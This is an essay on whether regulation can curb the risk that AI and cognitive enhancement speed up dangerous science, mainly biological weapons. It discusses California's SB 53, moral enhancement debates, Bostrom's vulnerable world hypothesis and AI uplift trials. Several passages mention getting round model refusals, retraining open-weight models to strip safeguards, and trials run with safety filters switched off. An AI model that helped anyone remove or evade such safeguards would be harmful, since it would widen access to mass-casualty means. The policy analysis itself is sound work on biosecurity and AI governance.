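# Can regulation manage the risk that AI and cognitive enhancement speed up dangerous technology?

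## What is feared, and where regulation can act

Artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive enhancement both increase the problem-solving ability that people can apply to science. Many of the results are welcome, especially new medicines. But nobody can ensure that science produces only safe discoveries, and some of the same work could lead to weapons that a small group could build and use. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu saw this as a reason to hesitate over cognitive enhancement well before current AI systems existed, and writers on AI safety have since raised a similar worry about AI. Whether regulation could limit the danger depends on which rules act at which point, so it helps to define the terms and then trace how greater ability might lead to harm.

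### The terms

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a healthy person's ability to learn, remember, reason or concentrate. Strictly, this includes schooling as well as drugs, brain devices and genetic selection or editing. *Smart Policy*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), separates "conventional" means such as education and information technology, which are uncontroversial, from "unconventional" ones such as drugs, implants and brain-computer interfaces. Debates about regulation concern the unconventional kind, although if faster science is the danger, good universities contribute to it too.

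Drug laws already restrict some cognitive enhancers, though legislators did not write them with weapons research in mind. In *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, Henry Greely and colleagues describe students who trade prescription stimulants such as Adderall and Ritalin to get better grades. In the United States, this trade is a crime that can be punished with prison.

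A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. This is hard to define in law because capability is hard to measure in advance. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as broad, adaptable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but they acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a statute. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025; text in the legal database AGORA) instead sets a numerical threshold. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning. But developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out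 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts.

Dual-use knowledge, materials or tools can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats dual use as a common property of scientific knowledge rather than one limited to a few fields. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a system built to discover medicines the task of finding the most toxic molecules it could. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. To use one as a weapon, someone would still have to make the substance and deliver it.

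Regulation means requirements that a public authority can enforce. It includes bans, moratoria (temporary bans), licences, compulsory audits, liability that lets victims sue for damages, and conditions on government research funding. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, so such a commitment differs from a rule even when the wording is the same. Bengio and colleagues count twelve AI companies that in 2025 published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

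Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier models with annual revenues above $500 million to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Developers still decide much of what goes into the framework, but they can now face a civil penalty for breaking it. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into ones that outsiders can monitor and enforce. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had argued for the same change two years earlier, because they thought self-regulation was a useful first step but would probably not protect the public without government backing.

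### From greater ability to harm

The fear is that greater problem-solving ability will speed up discovery, that faster discovery will put dangerous technology within more people's reach, and that someone will use it to do harm. Synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, is a useful example because harmless work in the field has already followed much of this sequence.

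An AI model that has learned patterns from large amounts of genetic data can speed up discovery by letting a research group consider designs it would never have reached by hand. In a more distant future, biologists with better memories and quicker reasoning might speed it up in the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used an AI model of this kind to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first use of generative AI to design at the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. Many of the designs such models produce fail, and a laboratory has to find out which ones, but testing a batch takes much less time than devising the designs by hand.

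A method that begins in one laboratory spreads as a published paper, then as a program that anyone can download, then as one that people without training can operate by typing requests in ordinary language. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order, so a buyer does not have to obtain infectious material. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group were fully open source. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that the spread of dangerous information may be irreversible once AI systems generate new knowledge quickly, which is hard to dispute for files that people have already copied.

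The example does not show harmful use. To make a dangerous counterpart of the bacterial virus, a malicious or careless person would have to acquire equipment, obtain controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures. Some experts think these obstacles still stop most novices. Bengio and colleagues see substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk, partly because law and ethics limit the experiments that could resolve it.

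Harm requires every link to hold, so blocking any one of them prevents it. If barriers at the four links each independently stopped half of all attempts, only one attempt in sixteen would get through (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). But the barriers are not independent. An AI system that helps someone design an organism may also advise that person on getting past technical and regulatory obstacles, so a single advance can weaken several barriers at once. The calculation also covers only one route to harm, and faster discovery keeps opening new ones.

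### Where each instrument acts

Other papers describe similar chains. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) traces misuse from the capabilities it requires to the harm it causes and then to society's response. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses five steps: an AI system's development, diffusion and use, the initial harm, and the wider impact. Both chains start from an AI system. When the worry is acceleration, scientific discovery is in the middle of the chain, so laboratories, journals and DNA suppliers are involved as well as AI companies.

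| Link | Instruments that act on it | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| More problem-solving ability | Registration, risk assessment and licensing for frontier models; approval and prescription rules for enhancing drugs and devices; limits on genetic selection or editing | AI developers; manufacturers, doctors and clinics |
| Faster discovery | Speed limits, meaning caps on how far a technology may scale up in a given period; moratoria; funding conditions; human approval of high-risk experiments | AI developers; laboratories |
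| Wider spread of the means | Limits on publication and on access to models; screening of DNA orders; export controls | Researchers and publishers; suppliers of DNA, chemicals and computer chips |
| Harmful use | Criminal law; disease surveillance, vaccines and other defences | Everyone, with governments doing much of the defensive work |

Rules that limit ability apply before anyone knows how people will use it. They have a practical appeal for AI because only a few companies train the most capable models. But a limit on what a model can do restricts cancer researchers as well as poisoners.

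Limits on the pace of development can be broad or narrow. Anderljung and colleagues mention avoiding large jumps in capability between generations as one standard that future frontier models might warrant. This would be a mild speed limit on AI development. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends much narrower limits, requiring a human to authorise high-risk experiments and restricting AI systems' ability to buy or synthesise materials by themselves. A laboratory could accept both conditions with little change to its ordinary work.

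Controls on the spread of dangerous technology can target knowledge or materials. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) draws on biosecurity for precedents for controlling knowledge, including norms about what to publish and institutional safeguards around access. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes a range of "structured access" arrangements, in which researchers use a powerful system under conditions and lose access immediately if they show dangerous intent. Material controls have the longer record in chemistry. As Anderljung and Hazell observe, much of the export regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals and their precursors rather than information about how toxic they are or how to make them. That choice makes sense because information is easy to copy, whereas chemicals have to be obtained and a supplier can refuse to sell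 them.

According to Bernardi and colleagues, criminal law works mainly through the threat of punishment, which deters some people before they act. It will do less to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. Defences do not depend on the attacker's motives. Better disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and antivirals that work against many viruses would help against both engineered and natural outbreaks.

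People disagree about how much weight to put on the early links and how much on the late ones. Bernardi and colleagues argue that limits on AI capability will become less feasible as costs fall. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A rule covering a fixed level of capability would have to apply to ever smaller actors, perhaps eventually to private citizens. This argument seems right, but it does not make the early links useless. A rule can move with the frontier and stop covering older levels of capability, and while only a few companies have a new capability, others can prepare defences against it. Bernardi and colleagues also want defences to complement limits on capability.

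### When a danger counts as managed

No rule will bring the risk to zero, so if that were the standard, the answer would always be no. A more useful standard is that a rule takes effect in time, applies to the actors who matter, and is enforced.

To arrive in time, regulation must take effect before the step that cannot be undone. For an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, that step is release, which may come long before any attack. Major legislation typically takes years while the best AI systems improve from month to month, an example of what scholars call the pacing problem. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave the public exposed. California's answer in Senate Bill 53 was to legislate but provide for revision by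 requiring a state department to advise each year on whether the definition of a frontier model still fits.

Reach concerns who and what a rule leaves out. A specialised biological model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under the California law, however useful it might be to somebody designing a virus. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out of their own definition because they thought more targeted rules suited them better. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may call for further legislation. They also excluded the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. No state or country can bind a developer that operates entirely elsewhere. It would be unfair to fail a single law for all these gaps, because reach depends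 on the whole set of rules, and one rule may cover what another misses. For example, screening by DNA suppliers could stop an order whatever software produced the design.

Enforcement needs an authority that can find out about violations and impose meaningful penalties. California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees responsible for assessing serious risks when they report dangers, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the penalties apply to, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Publicity may deter such companies more than the fine does.

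A rule can pass all three tests and still not be worth having, because it may also hold back beneficial science. *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, by Gordon and Ragonese, discusses the philosopher John Harris's objection that holding back cognitive enhancement would delay progress that saves lives. Narrower restrictions have the same drawback when they work. Removing virology from an AI model's knowledge might frustrate a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* acknowledges a further argument from proponents of open access, that restrictions concentrate power and may slow the search for countermeasures, in which case a rule meant to reduce danger could increase it.

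Anderljung and Hazell call this balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think limits on capabilities are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted intervention is available. By that reasoning, screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences is much easier to defend than slowing biological research in general, because screening places little burden on most researchers, while a general slowdown would greatly harm patients.

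## The argument that greater intelligence makes catastrophe more likely

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu argued that scientific progress was putting mass murder within reach of more and more people, and that drugs, implants or genetic changes that raised human intelligence would hasten this. They summed up the argument in five claims, which John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes in full before attacking them. Slightly shortened, the claims are:

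1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do the same amount of good.
2. As science advances, and cognitive enhancement would make it advance faster, small groups and even single individuals become able to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons.
3. Among billions of people there are bound to be some who want to do this, even if they are a tiny fraction.
4. Moral enhancement powerful enough to rule this out is not possible now and is unlikely to be possible soon.
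5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the badness, until people find and apply effective means of moral enhancement.

Moral enhancement means raising people's altruism or sense of justice through education or biomedical means. The evidence about weapons was already worrying in 2008, because scientists had built the polio virus artificially and others had modified mousepox, a relative of smallpox, so that it killed every mouse.

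Persson and Savulescu acknowledged that faster science would also help against epidemics and asteroids, and they did not try to work out whether these benefits outweighed the added risk. Harris calls this disclaimer disingenuous, because elsewhere in the paper they describe the added risk as unacceptable and say that eliminating it would take a moral enhancement of everybody. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu insisted that they had left that question open, but said they had since reached a stronger view. They speculated that technological development became a change for the worse, all things considered, about half a century earlier, when weapons appeared that could cause "Ultimate Harm", their term for the permanent loss of worthwhile life on Earth. In their view, it will remain so until people can handle such weapons responsibly.

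Even on the stronger view, they did not want to halt cognitive enhancement, because the search for moral enhancement might depend on it. The argument is therefore one reason against speeding up science for a regulator to weigh against the reasons in favour, but it does not by itself justify a ban.

### Whether harming is easier than helping

Harris mainly disputed the claim that harming is easier than helping. Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which one man killed 32 people within minutes, and said it is almost never possible to save 32 lives that quickly. Harris called this "manifestly absurd". He noted that in December 2009 a passenger overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit with 290 people on board. He also argued that 32 children in a queue can receive polio vaccine on sugar lumps in about the time the shooting took.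 To the objection that vaccines took a long time to develop, he replied that semi-automatic handguns did too.

Persson and Savulescu replied that what matters is how often people get the chance to do great harm or equally great good. Almost any driver could plough into a crowd on any day, whereas most people never get the chance to save as many lives. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to work in every country, including the worst governed. They thought spreading the disease would take less time and less medical knowledge.

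They have a better point about the choice of weapon. Even if vaccinating people against smallpox were exactly as easy as infecting them, an attacker could use a different disease, or no disease at all. Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stand and falls when someone removes a single one. Defenders likewise have to block every route, because an attacker needs only one.

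Harris is right that counting the minutes it takes to kill or save people reveals little about any particular weapon, and vaccination shows that defence can win outright. But the argument requires only one technology for which attack stays ahead of defence long enough for somebody to use it, not a general law that harming is easier than helping. Harris's most important answer is that enhanced scientists might produce an antidote in time. That is possible, but the same enhancement would also speed up work on the weapon, and the antidote might not come first.

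### How the number of capable people sets the risk

Suppose that N people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and that each of them does so in a given year with probability p. The chance that one particular person does not is 1 − p. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody has measured p. Setting it at one in 100,000, purely for illustration, gives these results:

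| People with the means (N) | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | practically certain |

The risk is higher in the last row than in the first because more people have the means to cause a catastrophe, not because they are more wicked. Persson and Savulescu expected "perhaps millions" of people to acquire the power to destroy life on Earth during this century, which would put the world in the last row unless p were much lower than the table assumes. If p were one in a million, the yearly risk from a million capable people would be 63%.

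In this formula, regulation can reduce the risk only by lowering N or p. Rules that keep materials, instructions or powerful tools out of most people's hands lower N. The threat of prison lowers p, and so would moral enhancement. Slowing science only delays the growth of N, but that leaves more time for other measures.

A regulator can reduce the risk much more by preventing the means from spreading than by making modest improvements once they have spread. While N × p is small, the yearly risk is roughly N × p, so halving either number roughly halves the risk. With 10,000 capable people, for example, halving p cuts the risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. With a million, it cuts the risk only from 99.995% to 99.3%, and returning to 1% would require a thousandfold cut in N × p.

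The formula also unrealistically gives everyone the same p. The risk depends on the sum of the individual probabilities, and someone who goes to great trouble to get round a safeguard is probably more dangerous than someone who needs the same material for a job. Ten thousand vetted laboratory workers could pose less risk than a few hundred people who obtained the material by deception. This supports checking who customers are as well as limiting how many there are.

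Independence is a more doubtful assumption. People imitate one another, join movements and respond to the same wars and crises. Suppose nobody wants to cause a catastrophe in nine years out of ten, and in the remaining year p is one in 10,000, so the long-run average is still one in 100,000. With 10,000 capable people, the average yearly risk falls from 9.5% to 6.3%. With a million, it falls from near certainty to about 10%. The near certainty in the table therefore depends heavily on independence. But in the bad year a million capable people would make about a hundred attempts, and police and hospitals would have to deal with all of them at once.

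The figures also assume that nobody stops an attack or limits the damage. If a million people are capable of an attack and the probability p that each attempts one in a given year is one in 100,000, defences that stopped 90% of attempts would leave a yearly risk of catastrophe of 63%. Stopping 99% would reduce it to 9.5%, and stopping 99.9% to 1%. Defence can therefore make up for a large N only if it is extremely reliable, and its failures are likely to be correlated. For example, a vaccine that doesn't work against an engineered strain will fail wherever that strain spreads.

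### A black ball in the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the worry in a more general form by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

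Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. If the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered this in the 1930s, he could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret, and a ban on physics would have led others to guess why. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. N stayed small mainly because of physics rather than anyone's choice, although Bostrom also partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts.

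The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems of coordination, especially where national security is at stake.
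- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

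Persson and Savulescu's fear corresponds to what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can bring it about. He thinks such people exist, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Even a disease that took five semi-skilled people a year to make would create this vulnerability if a single release could kill billions.

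Other vulnerabilities don't require malice. In Type-2a, powerful actors, usually states, have incentives to do enormous damage. The superpowers would have had such incentives in the Cold War if whoever struck first could have survived almost unharmed. In Type-2b, many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom's example is a much more severe version of global warming. Type-0 covers accidents that nobody foresees, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. The calculation with N and p fits Type-1 well but is of little use for an arms race, where N might be two and both parties might have reasons to act.

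Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and extremely expensive, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones.

Bostrom expects little from changing motives in Type-1 cases. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker, a hundred or many thousands. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the number of willing people prevents disaster only when the number required lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the possibilities range over three to six orders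 of magnitude, the risk falls by between 10% and 5%, which matches his estimate.

That leaves policing and global governance. To show what sufficiently effective policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. Some authority would also have to make every state comply, since the fatal attack could be launched from a single state that declined to take part.

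Bostrom sets out many of the objections himself. Such powers could protect a despot from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make everyone else timid and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, people might never learn that something better was possible. Waiting until the danger is obvious would avoid some of this, but a surveillance system takes years to build, and there might be only days of warning. Bostrom calls building the system and leaving it switched off "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designs that need the consent of several independent parties and reveal only necessary information, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

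False alarms are another problem. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. At exactly one in a million, a world of eight billion has 8,000 such people. A system that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would flag 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that the public might accept imprisoning innocent people at that ratio after several cities had been destroyed. It is very hard to imagine a democracy accepting it before any city was destroyed, when it would do the most good.

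The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the dangers of relying too much on governance. Those dangers deserve as much weight as the danger from technology. A global surveillance system would remove one risk, but it would itself be a technology that could let a small number of people do enormous harm.

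The hypothesis also supports much milder rules. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, closer tracking of key materials, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time, but they would still lower N or p without monitoring everyone.

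### Whether moral enhancement could make faster science safe

Persson and Savulescu hope to change people's motives, the remedy Bostrom is pessimistic about. They believe that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, where people knew one another and could affect only their surroundings. As *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* summarises the problem, people care much more about the near future and those close to them than about distant strangers. Education has helped, but in Persson and Savulescu's view moral progress since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates has been small compared with technological progress. They think people lack the motivation to act morally, since people often know what is right but fail to do it.

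This is why Persson and Savulescu are interested in biology. *Moral Enhancement* (Douglas 2008) defines a moral enhancement as one that can be expected to leave a person with better motives. Persson and Savulescu focus on altruism and the sense of justice, and they cite similarities between identical twins as evidence that both have a biological basis. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* lists candidates that include the hormone oxytocin, some antidepressants, the blood-pressure drug propranolol, and genetic treatment. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that if safe moral enhancements ever became available, there would be strong reasons to make them obligatory.

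Persson and Savulescu have since become more guarded. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), they say that biomedical means of moral enhancement are probably indispensable but perhaps less important than social and cultural ones, and concede that no biomedical treatment exists for many of the traits that worry them. They were replying to Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, who think that people become less hostile to outsiders when disease, scarcity and physical insecurity decline, and that social reform is therefore more promising than drugs.

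In *The perils of failing to enhance*, the philosopher Elizabeth Fenton (2010) saw a dilemma in the original argument. Research into enhancement could arm the corrupt minority, but stopping it would rule out the proposed safeguard, moral enhancement, which only scientific progress, perhaps accelerated by cognitive enhancement, could produce. Persson and Savulescu (2011) answered her in *The turn for ultimate harm*. In their reply to Harris, they address the same difficulty by asking why the world cannot accelerate science and direct some of it towards moral enhancement.

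This answer is coherent, but it means living through a period when people have the dangerous ability but not yet the remedy. Gordon and Ragonese try to shorten that period by rationing cognitive enhancement. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would receive it, under regulation. Once safe moral enhancement existed, other people could have cognitive enhancement if they also accepted moral enhancement. The plan keeps N low while the research continues. It also delays the work of the cancer researcher and the climate scientist. Gordon and Ragonese accept this delay because they see no way to remove it without bringing back the danger.

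Carter and Gordon deny that cognitive and moral enhancement are separate. They argue that cognitive enhancement aims at a good intellectual life, which takes wisdom as well as knowledge. They imagine a man who memorises sports statistics while his relationships collapse and he loses the ability to make everyday decisions. Few people would call this a cognitive success. Since wisdom is partly a moral good, Carter and Gordon conclude that aiming to enhance cognition properly means aiming at some moral improvement too, which makes cognitive enhancement less risky than Persson and Savulescu suppose.

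This is an attractive account of what people ought to want from enhancement, but it offers much less reassurance about an actual drug. A pill that improved only memory and concentration might not count as a full cognitive enhancement in Carter and Gordon's sense, but it would still help a chemist who was making poison. Harris makes a more practical version of the objection, arguing that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs and that education has done a great deal to reduce racism. Persson and Savulescu agree that education can reduce racism, but they point to the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as evidence that hostility can survive even when people appear respectable. Better reasoning probably improves some people's conduct, but the argument that greater intelligence makes catastrophe more likely concerns the people whose conduct it doesn't improve.

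Harris also objects on grounds of freedom. He quotes *Paradise Lost*, where God makes humanity "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He argues that without the freedom to do wrong, doing right is not a choice and there is no virtue in it. Persson and Savulescu reply that the objection fails on either view of free will. If people can be free even though prior causes determine their choices, an enhanced person is as free as a naturally good person is today. If freedom requires choices that nothing fully determines, no drug can fully determine them, so an enhanced person is still free.

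The second half of that reply weakens the case for enhancement, because an enhancement that works imperfectly may not change the people who worried Persson and Savulescu. The reply also addresses only what people could do after treatment, but making treatment compulsory itself restricts freedom. Ordinary regulation largely avoids this dispute because it can remove opportunities for harm without changing anyone's motives, as when a rule requires a pathogen to be kept in a locked laboratory.

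The most serious doubt is whether moral enhancement would reach the few people who are dangerous. A voluntary programme would appeal mainly to people who already wanted to be better. Andersson (2014) argues in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* that if people are too morally deficient to make the right decisions, it is hard to see why they would make the right decision about whether to enhance themselves. A compulsory programme would have to find people in hiding and cover hostile states. Harris points out that moral enhancement might reduce malevolence without eliminating it, and Persson and Savulescu's own argument implies that very few malevolent people are enough to cause a catastrophe.

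Moral conviction can be dangerous too. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) discusses the difference between making people act better and making them more motivated to be moral. Someone who sincerely believes that justice demands a massacre needs different beliefs, and stronger moral motivation could make them more likely to carry it out.

People can also cause catastrophes by accident. Harris borrows the astronomer Martin Rees's idea of the "global village idiot", a person who destroys a great deal through incompetence. Persson and Savulescu accept the point but reply that they called moral enhancement necessary, not sufficient. If accidents account for half of p in the calculation, eliminating malice only halves p, and with a million capable people the yearly risk stays above 99%. Harris hopes that cognitive enhancement would reduce such mistakes. It might, but more intelligent people may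 also attempt more dangerous work.

Moral enhancement looks more useful against harms that come from indifference. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* includes climate change and antibiotic resistance among the disasters under debate. It helps with these if even half the population behaves better, whereas enhancing only part of the population offers much less protection against weapons. Bostrom is doubtful even about harms from indifference. He supposes that people would refrain from a damaging act that raised their income by up to 1%, and that a dramatic increase in altruism would double this to 2%. Disaster would still follow if the act raised their income by more than 2%.

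### What changes when the intelligence is an AI product

In their 2011 reply, Persson and Savulescu named artificial intelligence among the technologies that many people might use to destroy life on Earth. AI can also replace cognitive enhancement in their argument, and most of the argument still holds. Whether harming is easier than helping does not depend on whether a human or an AI does the thinking, and a few people will want to cause harm whatever tools they have. AI that does useful scientific work will speed up science, though by how much has to be measured. Harris's objection about delayed cures also applies to AI.

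In one respect the argument is stronger for AI than for cognitive enhancement. An AI model can explain existing methods to a would-be poisoner who has never studied chemistry and help when something goes wrong, while a drug that improves memory does little for such a person. N can therefore rise even without new scientific discoveries. Enhanced people also take years to train, whereas a company can run many copies of a finished model at once.

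Cognitive enhancement and AI differ most in who controls the ability. Nobody else can switch off a person's permanent enhancement if that person's motives turn out to be bad. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a request, keep a record of it, close the account, and change the model for every user on the same day. The company's rules therefore partly determine how many people gain a dangerous ability, and a government can regulate the company. Gordon and Ragonese's plan to reserve enhancement for approved researchers would be difficult to enforce with a pill that people can resell, but a company could apply the same restriction to a model through an ordinary policy on who gets an account.

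Training a model to refuse harmful requests is also a little like moral enhancement, and it avoids some of the difficulties that Harris raised. The company can apply the training to every copy it runs, which no government could do with human beings. Users keep their own motives, so they keep their freedom to fall even if the model will not help them. If refusals stopped 99 out of every 100 people who would otherwise have succeeded, they would have the same effect as a defence that stopped 99% of attacks. In the earlier example, a million capable people would then produce a yearly risk of 9.5%. But one person who finds a way round the refusals can tell everyone else, and many of the refusals then fail together.

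All of this depends on the company keeping control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove the refusals. Such a model is closer to an enhancement drug on open sale, except that copying it costs almost nothing. Falling training costs also weaken the company's control, because other developers can then produce the same ability themselves.

Control by a few companies also creates a different danger. Bostrom describes a race to build machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. He classes this as a Type-2a vulnerability because a catastrophe could happen even if no developer wanted one. Checking customers and refusing bad requests would do nothing to prevent it. To help, rules would have to bind the developers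 themselves, including those in other countries.

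## How far AI and cognitive enhancement have sped up dangerous work

Experiments can test parts of the fear that AI speeds up dangerous work. To find out whether AI lets more people do such work, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI tool. The improvement that comes from using the tool is called uplift. Uplift for beginners raises N, the number of people with the means to cause a catastrophe. Uplift for trained scientists also leads to new means being developed sooner. Most of the evidence on AI comes from biology, and it looks alarming for tasks done on a computer but reassuring for tasks done in a laboratory.

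### What AI can do at a keyboard

Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly within their own areas of expertise. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

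By November 2026 many models could do this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of the Beam model, gives results for 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar set of questions about work with human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while human experts scored 31%. Beam scored highest, and its developer has an interest in publishing tests on which Beam does well. But the lowest score matters more for regulation, because when all 13 models outscore the experts, one company can do little to keep the answers from people by refusing such questions.

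*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets the experts attempted. AI working alone often did better than the novices using it, which suggests that they were not using it as effectively as they could. Safeguards made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining information relevant to dual-use work.

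*Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter article critical of the study, gives the accuracy behind the multiplier as about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The novices with AI still got most answers wrong, which is a good reason not to call them competent, but the increase would matter a great deal if each success were dangerous.

Earlier studies found much smaller effects. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study in which 100 people attempted written tasks about biological threats. GPT-4 improved their accuracy slightly compared with the internet alone, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The research institute RAND likewise found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI. These studies used different tasks and different people from Zhang's, so the difference in results does not measure AI progress, though newer models probably explain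 some of it.

### What happened in the laboratory

Between June and August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. All participants had to work out their own methods and choose materials from an inventory.

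The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used to carry genes into cells. Together they resembled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. With so few successes, a difference of one person is almost no evidence of which group had the advantage.

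The two groups differed more on partial progress. On growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together, which estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. Under the model, there was a 95% probability that the true multiplier lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so AI could have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

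The same statistical model estimated that AI raised the chance of completing all three core tasks by a factor of 1.32, again with a wide interval. Cubing the 1.4 estimate would wrongly suggest that AI nearly triples that chance.

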